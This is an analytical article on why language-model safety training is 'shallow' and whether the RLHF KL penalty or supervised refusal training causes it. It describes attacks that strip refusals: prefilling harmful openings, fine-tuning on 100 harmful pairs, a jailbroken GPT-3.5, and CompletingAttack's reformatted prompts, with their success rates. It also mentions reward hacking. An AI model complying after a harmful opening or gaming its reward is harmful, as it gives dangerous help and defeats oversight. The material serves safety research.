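# Shallow safety from supervised refusal training: does it refute the KL penalty as a cause?

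## Shallow safety, refusal training and the argument in dispute

Safety training teaches a language model to decline requests for help with weapons, fraud, burglary and other harm. Most chat models have gone through it, and most politely refuse plainly harmful requests. Researchers call the resulting safety *shallow* when the training has mainly changed the first few words of the model's answers. Such a model opens with "I cannot" where it would previously have complied, but if someone else supplies a compliant opening, it often continues much as it would have before safety training.

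Researchers disagree about why safety training produces shallow safety. One explanation is the KL penalty, a term that many developers include in reinforcement learning to keep the model close to the one it started from. But developers can also teach refusal by training a model to imitate written examples, without any such penalty, and several papers report that this produces shallow safety too. Whether that result refutes the KL explanation depends on what each kind of training does at each word of an answer.

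### Two ways to train a refusal

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt $x$ and the answer so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. If $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, the probability that the model $\pi$ gives to a whole answer is a product:

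$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each position thus has its own probability distribution, and that distribution depends on the text already in place, whoever put it there.

The base model is the pretrained language model before any safety training. It continues text in the style of its training data and has not been trained to refuse. Much of the work on this subject uses Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter base model that Meta released in 2023.

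Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from the base model's weights and a set of prompts with written answers, among them refusals of harmful prompts. Training raises the probability of those answers token by token. For one prompt and answer, the loss that training pushes down is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6 to the sum, and a token at 0.95 adds about 0.05. The base model appears nowhere in the formula; its only role is as the starting point. For the chat version of its model, Meta collected 27,540 written annotations, made two passes over the training data and counted the loss on answer tokens only, according to *Llama 2* (2023), the company's technical report.

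Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. The language model then writes its own answers, and training shifts it towards those with a high predicted reward. The usual objective is the expected reward minus a charge for moving away from a fixed reference model:

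$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

The second term is the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$. Meta used a $\beta$ of 0.01 for its 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the larger ones. Its researchers found the penalty useful for stabilizing training and reducing reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores from the reward model for answers that people rate poorly.

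Accounts differ on which model the KL penalty uses as its reference. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026), the theoretical paper closest to the KL explanation, defines the penalty relative to the base model. In practice, the reference has typically already had supervised training. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as typically the instruction-tuned model, and *Gemma* (2024), Google's report on its open models, describes a penalty that pulls towards the "initially tuned model". The difference matters because a penalty relative to a tuned model keeps the model being trained close to one that may already refuse, and whose refusals may already be shallow.

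Developers can also leave the KL penalty out. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert names GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the 2026 recipes that have dropped it in reinforcement learning for tool use. If the penalty were what keeps safety shallow, leaving it out during refusal training would be an easy remedy.

### KL divergence, position by position

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution $P$ is from another, $Q$:

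$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when $P$ gives a high probability to outcomes that are unlikely under $Q$. Exchanging $P$ and $Q$ generally gives a different value.

Because the probability of an answer is a product over positions, the divergence between two models over whole answers splits into a sum with one term per position:

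$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

Suppose that the reference model, faced with a harmful request, gives a probability of 0.01 to a first token that begins a refusal, and that training raises this to 0.95. Treating all other tokens as a single second outcome, the divergence at the first position is

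$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.01} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.99} \approx 4.33 - 0.15 \approx 4.2 \text{ nats}$$

Counting the tokens in "all other tokens" separately could only increase this figure. With Meta's KL coefficient of 0.01 per nat, the penalty would be about 0.04 units of reward. Suppose that, once the refusal is under way, the reference model already gives the next token a probability of 0.90. Raising that to 0.95 adds less than 0.02 nats. A model can therefore switch from complying to refusing with nearly all of the divergence at one position.

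The expectation in the sum is an average over openings that the trained model itself writes. A model that almost always begins with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so its behaviour after one contributes little to the penalty. To see that behaviour, researchers have to feed the model a harmful answer and compare the two distributions at each position, which gives the per-token KL profile. The profile uses the same kind of divergence as the penalty, but on text that seldom counts towards the penalty, and adding it up does not give the size of the penalty in training.

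The SFT loss could also be mistaken for a KL penalty because, as Lambert shows, minimising it amounts to minimising a KL divergence from the distribution of the training data to the model. That divergence measures how far the model is from the written answers. It does not keep the model near its starting point, so SFT has no KL penalty in the sense at issue.

### The evidence that safety is shallow

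The term "shallow" comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they call safety alignment shallow if it changes the base model's output distribution mainly over the first few tokens, to induce a basic refusal. A revised version with the same central measurements appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025).

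Their test set was HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions in eleven categories, with GPT-4 judging whether each output was harmful. The refusals were very uniform. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. So they tested the base models, which had received no safety training, by forcing each answer to start with one of these phrases, letting the model continue freely, and counting the harmful outputs.

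| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base, % harmful | Gemma-7B base, % harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

With the longest opening, the Gemma base model produced harmful output less often than the safety-trained Gemma did with no forced opening, which was 2.1% of the time. The judge scored only harmfulness, so an evasive or rambling continuation would count as safe, and the figures do not show that a base model refuses well. They do show that safety training can take a shortcut. Pretraining has already taught the model how a refusal continues, so safety training can get most of its visible effect by making the opening likely.

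Whether real safety training takes the shortcut is a separate matter, and the per-token KL profile bears on it. Qi and colleagues used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, that is, one stripped of its safeguards, to write harmful answers to the 330 instructions. They then computed, at each position $k$ of each answer $y$,

$$D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\right)$$

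For both the Llama pair and the Gemma pair, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. When given a partly written harmful answer, the safety-trained model predicted the next token much as the base model did. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training process, where human annotators have no reason to write a refusal that follows a harmful opening.

Behavioural test results agree with the KL profile. In a prefilling test, the experimenter writes the first tokens of a harmful answer and the model has to continue. Qi and colleagues report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of cases in which the model produces harmful output. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it rose from near zero to 42.1% after five harmful tokens and 51.5% after ten. Longer openings added little, with rates of 56.1% at twenty tokens and 57.0% at forty. Even then, over two-fifths of the answers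 stayed harmless, so the word "primarily" in the definition is justified. The profile needs the behavioural test beside it because a large KL divergence late in an answer shows only that the trained model differs from the base model there, and the difference could be for the worse.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, formalized the description as two conditions. Up to an early position $t_1$, the trained model matches the answers in the safety data to within a small tolerance. Beyond a later position $t_2$, its distribution differs from the base model's by less than a second small tolerance. Neither condition specifies how the model was trained, so they do not identify the cause.

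Later work still describes safety as shallow and uses the same measure. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on defending against attacks spread over several conversation turns, treats the shallowness of current models as known. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before answering, averages the same divergence over a dataset at each position and reports values that stay high as the answer continues. Common training methods therefore usually produce shallow safety, but other results are possible.

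### Depth and durability

Qi and colleagues also measured how quickly further training removes a model's refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 pairs of a harmful instruction and a harmful answer, at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 64. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% before the first update to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss and the gradients were largest at the first few tokens, where the model's distribution also changed most.

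This collapse measures durability, which is how much further fine-tuning a model's refusals survive, rather than depth, which is how far into an answer the training has changed the model. Greater depth does not guarantee durability. When the same researchers deepened the model's safety with examples in which a refusal follows a harmful opening, it withstood prefilling far better, yet fine-tuning on harmful data still broke it. Durability can also change while the starting depth stays the same. In another experiment, they fine-tuned the original chat model with an objective that strongly restrained drift at the first five tokens. After training on the hundred harmful pairs, the ASR was 4.6%, against 88.9% with the ordinary objective. The six-step result is good evidence that refusals are easy to remove, and that fine-tuning removes them largely by changing the model's behavior at the opening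 tokens. It cannot by itself show that a given model's safety is shallow, let alone explain why.

### What the measured models had been through

None of these measurements can separate the effect of a KL penalty from that of supervised training, because the safety-trained models had received both. The training of Llama-2-7B-Chat was especially mixed. After SFT on the written annotations, Meta ran several rounds of what it called RLHF, which used only rejection sampling up to the fourth version. Meta sampled several answers to each prompt from the 70B model, kept the one with the highest reward, and fine-tuned both that model and the smaller ones on it, much as in SFT. Reinforcement learning with the KL penalty came last and ran for 200 to 400 iterations. *Gemma* describes a simpler sequence for the first release of Google's models, with SFT followed by RLHF with a penalty.

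The profile compares the model before and after this process, as the base model and the finished chat model. The supervised stages might have produced all of the shallowness before the penalty applied, or the penalty might have prevented a deeper change that the reward would otherwise have produced. Qi and colleagues could not rerun the training from scratch to find out which, because Meta has not published the full pipeline.

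### The argument

The dispute comes down to a short argument against the KL account, the claim that safety stays shallow because a KL penalty holds the trained model near its reference:

1. According to the KL account, the KL penalty causes shallow safety.
2. SFT has no KL penalty.
3. Refusal training by SFT alone also gives shallow safety.
4. So something other than the KL penalty causes shallow safety.

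Young provides the closest theoretical support for the first line, analysing an objective with a KL penalty and concluding that later positions stay at the base model's distribution. For the third, Lyu and colleagues argue from the SFT loss itself that training concentrates on early tokens, and *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) tests base models with prefilling after ordinary SFT. If the premises hold, shallow safety can arise without a penalty, and the SFT-trained models need another explanation. This would not rule out the penalty as a cause in models trained with one, because two causes can each be enough to produce the same result.

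A defender of the KL account can dispute the argument at two points. One is the third premise, an empirical claim. The measurements on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma do not support it, for the reason just given. Supporting it would require evidence from models whose only safety training was SFT, preferably with a per-token KL profile for each, because a model can fail a prefilling test even though training has changed its later predictions.

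The argument is also weak where it moves from "no penalty" to "nothing holds the model near its starting point". SFT begins at the base model's weights and usually makes a limited number of small updates; Meta's supervised stage began at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and lasted two epochs. A model can therefore stay near its starting point simply because training stopped before it had moved far. If staying close for this reason has the same effect as an explicit penalty, the supervised case does not count against the idea behind the KL account, that staying near the starting model keeps safety shallow. A defender of the KL account would then have to give up the narrower claim that the penalty itself is the cause, and show that training an SFT model harder or longer on the same refusals makes its safety deeper.

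## The case that the KL penalty keeps safety shallow

The best support for the KL account is mathematical. The RLHF objective, expected reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the reference model, has an exact solution. If the reward depends only on the opening of an answer, that solution matches the reference model at every later position.

### The optimum of the penalised objective

Take a single prompt, and suppose that training could assign any probability to each possible answer $y$. The problem is then

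$$\max_{\pi} \; \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_y \pi(y) = 1$$

Adding a Lagrange multiplier $\nu$ for the constraint and differentiating with respect to $\pi(y)$, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does, gives

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \nu = 0$$

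Solving for $\pi(y)$ and restoring the prompt yields the optimum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. If two answers differ in reward by $\Delta$, the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other are multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. A gap of one $\beta$ multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a gap of five $\beta$ by about 148.

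The formula is much older than language models. Physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to 2005. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as a Bayesian update in which the reference model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. Under this interpretation, the prior stays unchanged wherever the reward provides no evidence.

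The behaviour at one position follows from adding up the optimal probabilities of all answers that share an opening. Let $W(y_{\le t})$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over all the ways in which the reference model might finish an answer that begins with $y_{\le t}$. Then

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot \frac{W(y_{\le t})}{W(y_{<t})}$$

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves the corresponding result for sequential decisions in general, where the optimal policy has the Gibbs form at every step.

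Now suppose that the reward depends only on the first $k$ tokens. At any position after $k$, the opening has already fixed the reward, so $W(y_{\le t})$ and $W(y_{<t})$ are the same number. The ratio is one, and

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \quad \text{for all } t > k$$

For example, let the reward be 1 for any answer that opens with a refusal and 0 for any other, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that opens with a refusal 1% of the time. The optimal policy opens with a refusal 99.6% of the time. After the opening, its token probabilities are exactly those of the reference model, so anyone who supplies a compliant opening gets the reference model's continuation. If the reference is the base model, this reproduces the pattern that Qi and colleagues measured.

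The penalty contributes to this result. Reward alone would require only that the model always open with a refusal. A model that continues from a harmful opening would score the same as one that breaks it off, and the penalty breaks the tie in favour of whatever the reference model does. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, in practice, the reward usually arrives at the end of the answer, while the penalty applies to each token. Departing from the reference late in the answer therefore increases the penalty and, if the reward doesn't depend on late tokens, adds no reward to offset it.

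However, if the reference is an SFT model, the optimum copies that model's later behaviour rather than the base model's. Practical algorithms also only approximate the objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, so a trained model may not reach the optimum.

### Young's theorems

Young comes to a similar conclusion from the gradient, the quantity that tells training how to change the parameters at each step. The objective to be minimised is

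$$H(\theta) = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y)] + \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}^{(t)}(\theta)$$

$\text{Harm}(y)$ is the harm score of a whole answer, $D_{\text{KL}}^{(t)}$ is the expected divergence from the base model at position $t$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on harm. Apart from scale and sign, this is the RLHF objective with reward $-\text{Harm}(y)$ and $\beta = 1/\lambda$.

Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished answer once the first $t$ tokens are in place. It moves up or down as each token arrives, and the harm of the whole answer equals the initial expectation plus all of these moves. Young uses this decomposition to show that the harm term's gradient at position $t$ is a covariance:

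$$G_t(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\!\left[\operatorname{Cov}_{y_t}\!\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The second quantity in the covariance is the change in parameters that would make a token more likely. The covariance can differ from zero only if some possible next tokens lead to more harm than others. Suppose that, at the first position, the model begins a refusal with probability 0.2 and otherwise begins to comply, and that the expected harm is 0.02 if it refuses and 0.90 if it complies. Raising the refusal token's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability, changes the expected harm at a rate of $0.2 \times 0.8 \times (0.02 - 0.90) \approx -0.14$, so training raises that logit. Ten tokens into a harmful answer, the expected harm might be 0.90 whichever token comes next. The difference in the bracket is then zero, and the harm term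 doesn't push training towards any token.

Young defines the *harm horizon* as the position by which the tokens so far have determined how harmful the answer will be. Beyond it, $h_t$ no longer depends on the next token, so the covariance is zero and so is the gradient. Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep safety, however well they are optimised.

A further theorem describes the point at which the harm term and the penalty balance. Young defines the *harm information* $I_t$, a measure of how much the token at position $t$ influences harm. For small $\lambda$, and with separate parameters for each position, the divergence at the balance point is

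$$D_{\text{KL}}^{(t)} = O(\lambda^2 I_t)$$

This is an upper bound on how fast the divergence grows. Doubling the weight on harm can roughly quadruple the divergence where harm is still undecided, but beyond the horizon, $I_t$ is zero and the model stays at the base distribution. This result is the closest of Young's to the KL account, because the penalty is one of the two forces in balance.

The bound rests on conditions that real training does not meet. If a unit of Meta's reward were on the same scale as Young's harm score, Meta's $\beta$ of 0.01 would correspond to a $\lambda$ of 100, which is not small. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, uses the same weights at every position rather than separate parameters for each, so an update aimed at the first token also shifts the predictions at the fiftieth. Young finds in an appendix that the divergence beyond the horizon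 can then be greater than zero. Young calls such a change incidental, shows that it has no covariance with expected harm, and predicts that the model will recover from harmful openings about as often as the base model does.

The proof does not establish that prediction. The covariance is zero because the harm is constant by assumption, which leaves open whether the incidental change makes refusals more or less frequent. An update that makes "I cannot" more likely at the first token might also make it more likely at the tenth. Young proposes measuring the recovery rate alongside the KL profile. The sustained divergence in *SAVeR$^2$* needs the same check, although its low values on general prompts suggest that the training changed something specific to safety.

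Young reports no experiments. He applies the framework to RLHF and to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. He does not analyse supervised fine-tuning. He also treats harm as a known function, but in practice a reward model estimates it, and that model may have its own horizon. The balance point describes where training would end up, and Young acknowledges that a run with early stopping may never reach it.

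### Which assumption does the work

The zero gradient beyond the horizon comes from the harm term alone, since the covariance there is zero even without the penalty. If each position had its own parameters, a model initialized from the base model would keep the base model's behaviour beyond the horizon throughout training, with or without a penalty. Lyu and colleagues likewise derive that gradients concentrate on early tokens in plain SFT, which has no KL penalty.

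What carries the result is the assumption that later tokens cannot affect the reward. Taken literally, this is false of most harmful openings. A model that has written "Sure, here is how" can still stop and refuse before giving anything away, and a sensible rater would prefer that answer to a complete set of instructions. Suppose that the reward reflects this preference. After a harmful opening, let $p_0$ be the probability that the reference model recovers, and let $\Delta$ be the extra reward for recovering. The penalised optimum then recovers with probability

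$$p^* = \frac{p_0\, e^{\Delta/\beta}}{(1 - p_0) + p_0\, e^{\Delta/\beta}}$$

Young proves a result of this form for a modified objective that keeps the KL term and adds a penalty for failing to recover. With a base recovery rate of 1% and a reward gap of $5\beta$, the optimal recovery rate rises to 60%, with a KL divergence of about 2.1 nats at that position. The table gives the optimum for other gaps and for a reference model that almost never recovers.

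| Extra reward for recovering | Recovery if the reference recovers 1% of the time | Recovery if the reference recovers once in a million times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.0001% |
| $2\beta$ | 6.9% | 0.0007% |
| $5\beta$ | 60% | 0.015% |
| $10\beta$ | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| $15\beta$ | over 99.9% | 77% |

With Meta's $\beta$ of 0.01, a gap of five $\beta$ is only 0.05 units of reward. If the reward clearly favoured recovery, a penalty this weak would keep safety shallow only if the reference model hardly ever recovered. Young makes the same reservation about the modified objective. The penalty it adds must grow with the logarithm of $1/p_0$, and deep inside a harmful answer the reference model's probability of recovering, $p_0$, may be tiny.

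A model trained on rewards for whole answers may come out shallow even when the optimum is deep. One likely reason is that it seldom writes the harmful openings from which it would have to recover. Suppose it begins one answer in 10,000 harmfully. A reward of 0.05 for recovering then adds at most 0.000005 to the average reward, which is far too little to steer a run of a few hundred iterations. The penalty is similarly weak, since a divergence of 3 nats after such an opening adds 0.0003 nats to the average, or 0.000003 units of reward at Meta's $\beta$. So neither the reward nor the penalty has much effect on how the model behaves in a prefilling test. Young's modified objective avoids this problem by drawing harmful openings from a separate distribution, so training includes them however rarely the model would write them itself.

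This leaves the penalty the smaller role of discouraging depth. Making a model recover at later positions means moving it further from the base model, and Young expects a trade-off with fluency and knowledge. A stronger penalty reduces depth: in the example with a 1% base rate, doubling $\beta$ while the reward stays the same cuts recovery at the optimum from 60% to 11%. But the penalty does not single out late positions. It penalizes a nat of divergence equally at the first token and the fiftieth, and at the optimum the divergence goes wherever it earns the most reward.

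The phrase "KL budget" can obscure this. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) describes shallow alignment as the case in which most of the budget goes to the first few tokens, and reports that its own method, which adjusts answers while the model is in use, spreads the divergence evenly. This description doesn't identify what caused the divergence to concentrate there. A KL penalty also doesn't set a fixed budget that the first few tokens could use up, so the optimum has a larger total divergence where recovery earns enough reward.

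### Work that blames the penalty

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) make the most direct case against the penalty in *Mission Impossible*, where they call the pull towards the reference model "exactly the problem". They start from the same optimum. Since $\exp(r/\beta)$ is always positive, any harmful answer that has some probability under the reference model keeps some after training, and an attacker needs only a prompt that brings it out. They add that the supervised stage does not eliminate such answers either, so in their account the penalty preserves a weakness that was already there.

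Their remedy, E-RLHF, keeps the penalty and changes what the reference model reads. For harmful prompts only, the reference receives a version $x_s$ with a prefix that asks for a response in line with community guidelines and ethical standards. The model in training still sees the original prompt $x$, and the penalty becomes

$$\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_s)\right)$$

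The penalty now pulls the model towards the answers the reference model gives after a prefix reminding it to behave. Su and colleagues tested a DPO version of this change on a public SFT model, using plain harmful requests and ten kinds of attack. Compared with ordinary DPO, the average attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and from 28.4% to 20.9% on a hundred prompts from AdvBench, a similar set. The score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 6.8 to 6.6. The wording of the prefix mattered a good deal. With one alternative, the HarmBench average was 41.9%, hardly better than ordinary DPO.

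These results make it plausible that the choice of reference affects how much harmful behaviour survives. They do not show what would happen without a penalty, because both versions had one. Even without a penalty, harmful answers would still have some probability because, as Young notes, a language model with the usual softmax output layer gives every token a probability above zero. Su and colleagues explain why harmful behaviour persists after training and can resurface under attack, but neither their argument nor their measurements address how far into an answer the training reaches.

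Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, come closer to blaming the KL penalty. They used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI language model, less toxic. Its average toxicity on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but its weights barely changed. Every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The components that promote toxic words were still there, and the model had learned to avoid activating them. Reactivating them made the model toxic again. Lee and colleagues suggest that the changes were so small and widely distributed because of the KL term, and note that ordinary fine-tuning has no such term.

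They offer this as a hypothesis, and their set-up allows another explanation. Training stopped after about 6,000 pairs, when the validation loss had levelled off, and a run that short might leave the weights close to where they began even without the penalty. The finding is also about weights and how easily the training can be undone, which is closer to durability than to depth in tokens.

### Three versions of the account

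None of these authors states the strict KL account, that the penalty keeps safety shallow in tokens. Young attributes the shallowness to the harm horizon, Su and colleagues explain why harmful answers survive, and Lee and colleagues write about weights. The strict account is best treated as a hypothesis that their work suggests. It also combines claims of very different strength, each of which needs its own evidence.

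| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Safety training is shallow only if it includes a KL penalty. | A model with shallow safety whose training had no penalty |
| Sufficient | A KL penalty makes safety shallow, whatever the reward and the data. | A model with deep safety whose training had a penalty |
| Contributor | A KL penalty makes safety shallower than the same training would without it. | Matched runs with and without the penalty that reach the same depth |

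Supervised fine-tuning on refusals can test the first version directly. A single well-measured model with shallow safety and no KL penalty anywhere in its training would refute it. That result would not refute the wider claim that safety is shallow only if something, whether a KL penalty or not, keeps the model close to where it started.

There is already a theoretical argument against the claim that the KL penalty is sufficient to keep safety shallow. The penalised optimum recovers from harmful openings most of the time once recovery earns enough reward, so the penalty cannot guarantee shallow safety by itself. SFT results have no bearing on this claim, which only covers training with a penalty.

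The claim that the KL penalty is one contributor to shallow safety is the most modest version and the hardest to test. Comparing an SFT model with an RLHF model cannot isolate the penalty's effect, because the two also differ in their loss, their data and the source of the answers they are trained on. The right experiment would be to run reinforcement learning twice from the same starting model, with the same prompts and reward, and set $\beta$ to zero in one run. Training without the penalty is technically feasible. *DAPO* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning system that omits the KL term, on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning may have to move far from its initial distribution. However, that system rewarded correct answers to verifiable tasks, and a test of the KL account would need to reward refusals.

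## What refusal training without a KL penalty produces

The argument against the KL account depends on the factual premise that supervised fine-tuning on refusals produces shallow safety even without a KL penalty. A related claim is that such refusals are not very durable. The evidence for the two claims differs a good deal.

### What a clean case requires

A clean case has to meet conditions on the starting model, the training objective and the authorship of the refusals.

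The starting model must be a base model that has never been through reinforcement learning. Some experiments add refusals to a finished chat model instead, as Lyu and colleagues do for their plain-refusal baseline. A chat model already opens its replies to harmful requests with a refusal almost every time, so another written refusal adds little to the SFT loss and produces only a small gradient. If the model then fails a prefilling test, the weakness may be left over from its earlier training.

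The training objective must contain neither a KL penalty nor a distillation term. Distillation trains a model to match another model's token probabilities, usually by minimising a KL divergence between them. If the other model is the starting model, the distillation term is itself a KL penalty. If it is a chat model, the model being trained copies its probabilities at each position, including any shallowness in them.

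The training refusals must be written by people or by a model trained without a KL penalty. SFT moves a model's outputs towards the distribution of its training answers. If a chat model trained by RLHF wrote those answers, a KL penalty may have shaped that distribution, and a defender of the KL account could say that the penalty had acted indirectly.

Training on refusals written by a chat model weakens the inference less than starting from a chat model does. The refusals show how the chat model opens its answers, but ordinary refusals contain no harmful opening, so they don't show how it would continue from one. They can pass on uniform wording, which may make the first few tokens easy to learn, but human annotators working from a single set of guidelines might well produce uniform wording too.

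### A few hundred examples make a base model refuse

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, showed that it takes little supervised training to produce refusals. They started from three base models, LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and Falcon-7B, and trained them on 20,000 general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset plus 100 to 2,000 harmful instructions with safe answers. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them, with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and a batch size of 128. They trained for four epochs, which is fewer than 700 updates, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

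LLaMA-7B trained without safety examples gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions checked by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples to the training data substantially reduced harmfulness. With 2,000, the model also refused more than half of a set of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo.

The starting models and the objective meet the conditions for a clean case, but the refusals do not, because they were written by GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model whose training almost certainly included a KL penalty. One sample answer opens with "I'm sorry, but as an AI language model, I cannot".

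The larger problem is the choice of tests. Bianchi and colleagues deliberately tested direct requests, not adversarial attacks. On one test set, they counted refusals by checking whether the answer began with "No" or "I am sorry", so a model that had learned only to say those words would have scored perfectly on it. Their results show that SFT alone can make a base model refuse, but not how deep or durable the refusal behavior is.

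### Completing an answer that has already begun

The best behavioural evidence on depth comes from a baseline in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan et al., 2024), which proposes a method for training models to refuse at any point in an answer. For comparison, Yuan and colleagues also trained base models with ordinary SFT on refusals, which they call vanilla safety training.

The experiments used the base models of LLaMA3 and Mistral in two sizes each. The training data contained 60,000 general instructions, filtered to remove refusals, and 6,000 safety examples with answers by GPT-3.5-turbo. Training lasted two epochs at a batch size of 128, or about 1,000 updates. The two smaller models were fully fine-tuned at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, and the two larger ones were trained with LoRA at $10^{-4}$.

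The attack closest to a prefilling test is CompletingAttack, devised by Yuan and colleagues. It removes the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's and rewrites the question as the beginning of an answer. For example, a question about forging a check becomes a sentence announcing the detailed steps, followed by "Step 1:", and the model continues the text. The researchers judged the outputs for 200 harmful questions by hand. The table compares the results with those for JailbreakChat, a collection of popular role-play prompts that leave the chat format intact.

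| Base model after plain SFT | JailbreakChat ASR (%) | CompletingAttack ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 9.5 | 82.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 17.5 | 93.0 |
| Mistral 8×7B | 42.5 | 94.5 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 41.0 | 95.0 |

The smaller models had learned to refuse, since they resisted most of the role-play prompts. But once the text looked like the start of a compliant answer, they nearly always continued it. LoRA was not the reason, since LLaMA3-8B scored 92.0% with LoRA and 93.0% with all its weights trained.

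CompletingAttack is still not a prefilling test, because it removes the chat format in which the model learned to refuse. A model could therefore fail because SFT tied its refusals to that format, even if training had changed its behavior at later positions within the format. The missing format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the ASR fell from 95.0% to 25.0% when Yuan and colleagues trained LLaMA3-70B on examples in which a refusal follows part of a harmful answer.

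Yuan and colleagues also do not report how often the raw base models complete the same texts, so the figures do not show whether SFT reduced this behaviour slightly or left it unchanged. The general instructions may even have increased it, since they outnumbered the safety examples ten to one and taught the models to answer helpfully and at length.

The position of refusal words such as "sorry" also suggests that a model trained on ordinary refusals seldom turns back once it has begun to comply. In the safe answers that LLaMA3-70B wrote after plain SFT, only 20% of these words came after the start. The share was between 50% and 55% with the method that trains refusals throughout an answer. The model wrote the text being counted, so these figures depend on how often an attack got it to begin complying.

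### The missing KL profile

High attack success alone does not establish shallow safety, because training may have changed a model's later predictions without making them any safer. This is quite likely after plain SFT on 60,000 general instructions, since the model has learned a new style of answering that affects every position. Its per-token KL profile might stay well above zero even though the model completes harmful answers as readily as before.

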